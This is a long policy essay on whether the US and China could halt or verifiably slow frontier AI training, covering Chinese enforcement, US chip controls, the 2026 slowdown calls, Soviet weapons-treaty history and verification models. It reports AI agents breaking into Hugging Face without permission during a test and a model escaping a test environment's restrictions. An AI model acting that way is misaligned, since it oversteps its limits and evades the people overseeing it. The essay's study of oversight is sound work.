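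Graylin's and Triolo's accounts can both be true, because Graylin was mainly describing developers and regulators, while Triolo was describing safety institutions. Concern about runaway AI has reached China's leaders and researchers but has not yet changed what most companies do. The clearest example of experts changing a Chinese AI rule is still the 2023 revision, which loosened the rule. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies.

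Regulators could close much of this gap with their existing tools. A Chinese technical standard requires companies to test their models for 31 kinds of risk, most of them related to content. Officials could add tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons or evades human control. They would also have to require tests during training to catch a danger before a model is finished.

Foreigners can do some of the testing because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. In August, Kimi K3, made by the Beijing start-up Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times. But outsiders can usually test a model only after its developer has published it, which is too late for a halt.

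### How a domestic training halt might work

If China's leaders decided to stop large training runs, officials would have to do at least six things.

1. Write the rule. The party and the State Council would choose a limit on the compute used for one model. They would have to say whether it included later rounds of training, which can add a great deal to a model's abilities. The NDRC would probably want a higher limit than the security agencies.
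2. Find the developers and their chips. The list of companies would be short: Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and a few others. Existing registers cover public services, not training runs, so officials would also need data-centre records and electricity bills.
3. Stop the runs in China. Engineers would save each partly trained model and end the job. Inspectors would then compare the operators' records with power use. Cutting the electricity would be a last resort, because it could also shut down AI services that hospitals, factories and government offices use.
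4. Stop the runs abroad. Chinese officials cannot switch off a data centre in Malaysia. They would have to order companies to end their rental contracts, then check payments and data transfers.
5. Secure the models and the people. Officials would ban the publication of unfinished models and limit who could copy them. They might also stop senior researchers from leaving, as they did with the Manus executives.
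6. Keep checking. Central inspectors would need access to state laboratories and the armed forces as well as private companies. Otherwise, the halt might simply move the work into the state.

A united leadership could probably stop the best-known companies' domestic training runs within days. Huawei's newest AI system links up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, and an installation of that size would be difficult to hide from the power company. Undeclared chips would be harder to find. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) cites a researcher's rough estimate that about a third of the AI computing capacity inside China came from chips obtained by evading American controls. Owners of such chips might hesitate to declare them even to a friendly government, for fear of exposing their suppliers.

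Training runs abroad would be the biggest gap in Beijing's enforcement. When Graylin visited in July 2026, Chinese developers still trained their frontier models largely on advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, which they used through partners abroad. Closing every large computing site in China could therefore have missed much of the work it was meant to stop. Beijing would still have power over the companies' owners and staff at home, but it would need help from foreign governments or cloud providers to confirm that the companies had obeyed.

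### The brake from Washington

American chip controls have so far slowed China's frontier developers more than anything else, including Chinese regulation. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres anywhere that use advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

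The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule would stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. The rule regulates what data centres do with American chips, so it does not depend on the disputed legal theory behind the Anthropic order.

Chinese companies reported an effect within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train and that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Zhipu also delayed its next model. Tencent expected little effect on its cloud business, because it mostly runs existing models and can do so on fairly few Chinese chips. The controls therefore mainly affect training, the activity that a frontier slowdown would target.

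Companies have an interest in blaming Washington for delays, and a forecast made in the week of a new rule is weak evidence of the rule's lasting effect. But other evidence suggests Washington's controls have slowed the companies. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that adapting models to them took up engineers' time. By one estimate, China has about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 70%. Beijing's own rules also add costs, as Zhipu warned investors before its share sale, but they apply mainly to what companies release.

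The controls are a poor substitute for a slowdown that Beijing chose. They apply equally to dangerous training and safety research, and they encourage China to build the chips it cannot buy. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's own chips could already train very large models and that production would increase in 2027 or 2028. Lau expected the restrictions to speed up China's chip industry. Graylin considers the controls a real burden but expects further tightening to achieve less because Chinese companies have learned to adapt.

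As foreign data centres become harder to use, more Chinese training will probably move to sites inside China. The government already helps allocate the country's capacity for making advanced chips, so it would find it easier to see who was training models and to stop them. But if China no longer needed foreign chips, it would have less to lose by breaking an agreement to slow down.

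## The slowdown calls of September 2026 and the two governments' answers

American chip controls have slowed Chinese developers, though Beijing had not decided to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown at home, followed by an agreement between rivals. Neither government had tried this approach. Both responded within days, but neither ordered its developers to slow down.

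### How the warning became public

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents taking a cybersecurity test worked together without permission to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They wrote that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

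The Soviet ministry behind Chernobyl's reactors had kept its inquiry into an earlier accident secret, whereas OpenAI's rivals could read about the break-in within weeks. But OpenAI had decided which investigators to admit and on what terms. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the *Brief independent investigation* called those terms "extremely restrictive" and suggested a law requiring companies to accept investigators after a serious enough incident.

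On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, though their published comments showed that they disagreed about much else (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). In a copy of the list, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), which suggests that some employees in a democracy also worry about being identified.

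The warnings became blunter in September. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that his post had 172 million views within about a week. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who stayed at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%.

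These people took their concerns to the public, and no official could stop them. An AP-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) found that by early October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The United States had managed the first of the six steps, noticing the danger, largely because of outside accountability.

### What Amodei proposed

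In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that this development could become too fast for people to control. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack but more capable could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

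Amodei proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study dangerous behaviour that earlier models were too weak to show. His plan had three steps, which governments and companies did not have to take strictly in order.

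1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. They would check the company's safety practices and training methods, and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side was complying.

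The first step was meant to let outsiders verify that companies kept any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it immediately and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks. METR can publish a damning report, but it cannot fine a developer or stop a training run.

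The second step would also need government involvement. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", probably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. On 4 September, the legislators behind three of the strongest state AI laws had asked the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves (New York State Assembly, 2026). If federal law forbids parts of such a framework, the companies cannot simply adopt it.

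Amodei's plan combined a slowdown at home with pressure on China. He asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Without these measures, a slower American industry would give Chinese developers time to catch up. But the measures also gave Beijing a reason to treat the whole plan as an attack.

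*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that evening. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported Sam Altman's statement that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also responded favourably. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, which profits from large training runs, had publicly opposed a slowdown.

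These executives risked little by agreeing in public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current positions would benefit Anthropic, so someone else needed to set the terms even if its proposal was sincere.

### Washington's answer

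On 15 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said laboratories should be accountable for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cites Reuters for both remarks. Amodei had proposed a weaker measure than the moratorium Johnson rejected.

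President Trump gave a fuller answer on 29 September, when he and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that its supporters called it "morally binding" and that it left room for later legislation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI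 companies instead of regulating them.

Some members of Congress wanted more. In August, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, had backed the employees' petition and called for mandatory rules (Gottheimer 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). By early December, legislators had introduced three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how much they would restrict developers.

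- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Officials could also limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

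None of these proposals is law. The power to block a release would give something like the June suspension of Anthropic's models a firmer legal basis. Only the SAFE AI Act would let officials control the pace of development itself, which was the subject of the September calls.

Meanwhile, the known delays to American training came from the companies. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment. He said the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Six weeks is a real sacrifice when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But Anthropic set the length of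 its own delay, and nothing obliged its rivals to match it.

### Beijing's answer

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan noted that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. But the White House had suspended Anthropic's models in June and would soon choose self-regulation over the binding rules Amodei wanted.

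On 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would hamper global governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. The Global Times quoted several experts who criticised the proposal. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's eventual cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to do so while it carried on.

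Xiang had a point, since Amodei did want both, and Chinese officials had no reason to welcome a plan whose first concrete effect on China would be fewer chips. Ma's prediction has held up less well. He was right that no American law would follow, but Anthropic delayed its own training two months later.

The message was still the same at the end of the year. On 2 December Gao Wen, one of China's best-known computer scientists, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount."

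The US and Chinese governments agreed on AI guardrails at a summit in May 2026. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed the move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. China has also promoted a new international organisation for AI cooperation, which could let it shape common rules without joining an American scheme. A hotline could help if an accident crossed borders, but none of these arrangements has led either government to limit training.

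### Why an open warning produced no American order

Most of the people who raised the alarm did not ask for an immediate order to slow down. The petition sought tools for a possible future slowdown, and Amodei wrote in November that a pause was both "infeasible and undesirable". Officials who wanted to do little could therefore agree with much of what they heard. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious. He thought that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last. The executives with the easiest access to the White House did not call for such a pause.

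Companies may also have too much influence over the government that would restrain them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the AI industry's growing political and economic power as one way governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett expects companies to lobby against restraint because their leaders believe in AI's benefits and stand to gain enormously from it. Companies could also use their own models to persuade the public. He cites one that apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics.

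The events of September fit this account only partly. Several company leaders publicly favoured a slower pace, and the government was less willing than they were to make it compulsory. Still, the voluntary accord left the companies in control of most of the details, as Mann's view of democracies as weak against dominant groups would predict. Barnett thinks company influence can be reversed, but that progress in training methods is almost impossible to undo. Even if voters later forced Congress to act, regulators might by then face models that need far fewer chips to train.

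Veto players help explain why Congress passed nothing, since the Speaker of the House opposed a moratorium. They do less to explain the administration's failure to act, since it had shown in June that it could stop a model's release with one letter. It could not easily use its export powers to restrict training inside the United States, but it did not ask Congress for powers that would let it do so. The process failed at the second step, deciding to act, before the obstacles to giving an order mattered much.

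The US government did act on the part of Amodei's plan that slowed China. Its November rule on remote access to American chips closed much of the gap he had complained about. The rule put little burden on American developers and fitted the goal of staying ahead.

### Why Beijing left its power unused

Beijing could have slowed its developers without a new law or a coalition partner, and it had stopped other industries on less evidence of catastrophe. But its leaders' interest in regime security mostly favours fast development, and the warning came from a foreign competitor after an accident at another foreign company. People who believed that the United States wanted to hold China back could easily see the call to slow down as another attempt to do so.

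A slowdown would also have hurt China more than it appeared to. If Chinese developers had slowed first, they would have fallen even further behind companies that Beijing saw as tools of American power. The leadership's ability to impose that loss on Alibaba or DeepSeek did not give it a reason to do so.

The two refusals also reinforced each other. Johnson cited China as a reason not to stop, and Chinese experts cited American ambition. Axios had described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone slowed down. Suppose each government values slowing together at 3, racing together at 1, racing while the other slows at 4, and slowing alone at 0. Each government then does better by racing, whether the other slows (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0).

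Control over companies does not change these numbers, because a government cannot use it to bind a foreign rival. A government can use it to solve the dilemma among its own developers by binding them all at once, and either government could have done so.

A shared fear of disaster could change these payoffs. If leaders thought that even the winner of the race might lose control of its AI, the value of racing alone might fall from 4 to 2. Each government would then prefer to slow down as long as the other did too. This is roughly why Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Americans need to make China's leaders properly afraid of the technology. But slowing alone would remain the worst outcome, so each side would still race if it expected the other to. Fear would therefore be enough only if each government also believed that the other had really slowed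 down.

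## Soviet biological weapons and whether rivals would believe an AI halt

On 10 April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, a few months after its leaders had approved a plan to build better ones. They hid the programme for the next 17 years. This deception is a strong reason to distrust an autocracy's promise to stop work on a dangerous technology. Soviet officials, in turn, doubted that the United States had ended its own biological weapons programme, although it had. But in 1986 they let American scientists check that the Soviet Union had halted nuclear tests.

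### A treaty without inspectors

Britain proposed a draft treaty against biological weapons in July 1969, and President Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November that year. Leitenberg writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that American and Soviet negotiators dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, but it has no inspection system to check compliance.

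The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, using germs found in nature. The new programme used genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or resistant to antibiotics. Early users of this technique in the West paused some of their experiments in 1974. Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research, did much of the Soviet work. Including sites run by the military and several ministries, the programme had 40 to 50 facilities. Some could have started producing thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

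Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes the expansion largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, feared that Soviet biology was falling behind and saw that weapons would attract money for the field. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. The programme was more secret than the nuclear one because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Very few people even on the General Staff knew of it, so hardly anyone could object to signing a ban the country meant to break.

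### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military plant in Sverdlovsk, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports at least 68 deaths. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records (*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*).

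When rumours reached the West, American analysts went back through satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and learned that the defence minister had visited the city. They concluded that the spores had escaped into the air, but they couldn't prove it because Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He distrusted the agency's second-hand sources and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. He changed his mind after Russia let him visit in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, and most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, as his team reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax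 outbreak of 1979* (1994).

Even then, experts disagreed about what the plant had been doing. Meselson estimated that less than a gram had escaped, which could have come from the defensive research that the treaty allows. American weapons specialists thought the amount must have been pounds. An AI treaty that allowed safety research would lead to similar arguments, because training a model to misbehave in order to study it takes some of the same equipment as training a more powerful one.

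### Defectors and denials

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow.

Internal documents in Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show why Soviet officials kept lying. In January 1990, the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister objected that an exchange would contradict earlier Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down. Officials also misled one another and the president, Mikhail Gorbachev. But Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme while he was denying it to Western leaders.

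British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted the violation and banned the programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected that year, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). Russia promised access to its military laboratories in September 1992, but the talks to arrange it failed, and the three main sites have stayed closed. Russia now officially says the Soviet Union had no offensive programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

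### The American halt that Moscow doubted

The United States destroyed its biological weapons while American and foreign reporters watched. In August 1972, four Soviet officials led by health minister Boris Petrovsky toured former weapons laboratories that the United States had barely begun to convert into a cancer research centre. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial.

Former Soviet weapons scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that they all had to attend briefings where the KGB said the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Some found the briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known that the American programme had ended, but may not have told their subordinates. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for weapons.

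American agencies gave Moscow a further reason to doubt Nixon's announcement. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After the announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons work. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

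It is unclear how much harm the deception did. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history suggests that Soviet officials increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg notes that the Central Committee documents he obtained never mention the deception. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision to expand, so the omission proves little.

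If an American president ordered a real AI halt, Beijing might still not believe it, either because an agency was running its own operation or because Chinese officials found suspicion useful. Openness would help only if the other government's experts could check the halt for themselves and report honestly to their leaders.

### A nuclear test halt that Americans could measure

On 29 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons for five months from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He extended the moratorium four times, until the end of 1986, and pressed the United States to join.

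The White House responded to Gorbachev's halt in nuclear testing by inviting Soviet experts to measure an American test with their own instruments, according to a 1985 statement held by the Reagan Library. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reported that President Reagan said the United States could not stop testing until it had caught up militarily. The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* pointed out that Gorbachev had stopped only after completing the year's Soviet tests. When he proposed talks on a test ban in 1986, American officials called it "a propaganda ploy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials View Speech as Propaganda*.

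The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, then tried to settle the question of verification. In May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. The permanent instruments, in holes 300 feet deep, could detect the shaking from underground nuclear blasts equal to only a few tons of explosive, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). By late summer its scientists were working at three places around the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. One participating scientist told the Los Angeles Times (*Seismology Experts*) that he strongly suspected the Soviet motives were not just scientific but thought the experiments would be valuable anyway.

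The American government was less welcoming. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed station sites near the Nevada test site only if they also watched an American test and a demonstration of an American measuring device. The Soviet Academy of Sciences declined, so the seismologists could not see the sites.

The stations did not change the administration's mind, since it also wanted to keep testing for military reasons. They had more effect in Congress, where the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year. The NRDC said its project had led to the vote, though it had an interest in claiming the credit. Congress dropped the measure when the House and Senate negotiated a joint bill.

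After an American test in early February 1987, Gorbachev said he was no longer bound by the moratorium on nuclear tests. Later that month, Soviet officials told the Americans in Kazakhstan to switch off their equipment for at least three days because a test was coming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. The Americans could therefore check that the Soviet Union was not testing, but they could not study its tests.

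The Soviet government was hiding Biopreparat, its illegal biological weapons program, throughout the NRDC's project to monitor nuclear tests. In November 1986, during that project, the Politburo was discussing what to do about the weapons. Americans could believe Moscow about nuclear tests without trusting it in general, because they had their own instruments in the ground.

### Do leaders pay for broken promises?

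Some political scientists think a government's institutions can make its word believable even without instruments to verify it. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down incurs an "audience cost" at home, such as losing votes. This risk discourages bluffing, so foreign governments have reason to take the threat seriously. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders usually face higher audience costs and can therefore signal their intentions more convincingly.

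Jessica Weeks replied in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many autocrats also have a domestic audience. In a one-party state, senior officials may be able to remove a leader who embarrasses the country. She argued that this makes the leader's threats credible if the officials can act together and dislike seeing him back down, and if foreigners can see that they might punish him. In data on past disputes, she found that one-party states signalled their resolve about as well as democracies, while personal dictatorships did worse.

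Later critics doubted the whole mechanism. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders avoid making clear threats they might have to carry out, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether the leader is consistent. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012) that many of the disputes in the usual data contained no threat. When they looked only at actual threats, democracies did no better than autocracies.

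All these studies are about threats, and an audience would find it harder to enforce a promise to halt AI. Anyone can see a leader back down from a threat, but voters cannot punish secret cheating until they learn of it, and they might approve of it if they thought the rival was cheating too. In the Soviet biological programme, most of the people who could have punished the leadership either did not know about the violation or supported it. Weeks's argument may also apply less to China now that Xi Jinping has concentrated power in his own hands.

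Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that great powers would comply with an AI treaty mainly to protect their reputations, unless each could switch off the other's chips. The Soviet Union faced few consequences for breaking the biological weapons treaty while nobody could prove that it had. Concern for its reputation is therefore likely to restrain a government only to the extent that others can catch it breaking a treaty.

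### What foreigners could check in an AI halt

Without permission, foreign intelligence agencies could photograph a large data centre by satellite and use sales records to trace where many of the chips went. But they would know only that a site existed and was running, much as they knew about the trucks at Sverdlovsk.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the few factories that make them instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Developers are getting better at linking several smaller sites for one training run, so a search for giant buildings might miss such a run. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites. Smuggled chips in China would leave a gap in the count.

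Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips were doing. Power readings alone are unreliable evidence, especially if the operator is trying to mislead inspectors. Operators can falsify their own readings, as Chinese power plants have done with pollution reports. Alternatively, each site could keep a register of its computing jobs, and inspectors could rerun a sample of them on machines that both sides trust. The register would have to be nearly complete. A site with 10,000 chips, each doing 500 trillion useful operations a second, could use an unrecorded 5% of their time to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about six and a half weeks.

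Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot sends its users only text. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but give the group a very slow link to the outside. The group could still run a chatbot for customers but would be little use in a larger training run. This method needs only small changes to existing equipment, while most of the report's other technical methods need years of development.

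Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a more detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants governments to stop the development of AI much smarter than people. The draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴.

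Research would be much easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100s. A team could run such experiments on a cluster half the size of the one the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. However, a secret team would eventually need more chips to test its ideas on large models, which would raise the risk of discovery. AI systems that can do research would make hiding easier, because a government could copy them instead of recruiting researchers.

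Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research or make violations less likely, including interviews, resident auditors, searches and automated reviews of a company's code. He puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects and suggests offering asylum to them and their families. The Soviet case supports this, since Pasechnik revealed more than years of satellite images had. But the Chinese AI researchers who have reportedly had to hand in their passports could not leave the country to expose a violation, so Washington would have less reason to believe that China had halted.

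### Why an AI agreement could get harder to keep

Monitoring has to catch a violation while there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents a model in which that time shrinks during a pause, even if both sides comply.

Gan starts with a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month. At first, 81% of its progress comes from those ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

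In a simpler version, where the follower's own research keeps a constant speed, the follower catches up in ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *d* months. *d* is the share of the gap that borrowed ideas close each month, and *u* is the ratio, at the start, of progress from borrowed ideas to progress from the follower's own research. If *u* is 3.9 and *d* is 0.132, catching up takes about 12 months.

If both countries paused, their models would stay the same, but their compute would double every six months. Gan assumes that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so a secret programme that started a year into the pause could do its own research at twice the speed. It would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7.

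Gan then asks whether both governments would still want the agreement. Each government's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other races. A cheater caught in time ends up in a race, so if the chance of being caught in time is *p*, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2*p*. This falls below the 2.5 from pausing once *p* exceeds about 32%.

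Suppose monitoring at intensity *m* would detect cheating *m* times a month on average. The chance of catching a cheater within *w* months is then 1 − e^(−*mw*). The agreement works only if this chance is at least 32%, which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and pausing together instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so each country will accept an *m* of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. The other side must therefore have at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months to respond.

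| Month of the pause | Time for a cheating follower to catch up (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain over racing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | +0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | +0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | +0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | +0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that at least one government would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to at least month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in responding would end the agreement at month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research would make cooperation more valuable and extend the agreement to month 25.5.

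If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up sooner, in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement could therefore become harder to sustain if China closes its gap in chips.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, and it leaves out the risk that inspections expose military or commercial secrets. It treats compute growth as inevitable, although a treaty could limit new chips. If compute stopped growing, the time to respond would stop shrinking.

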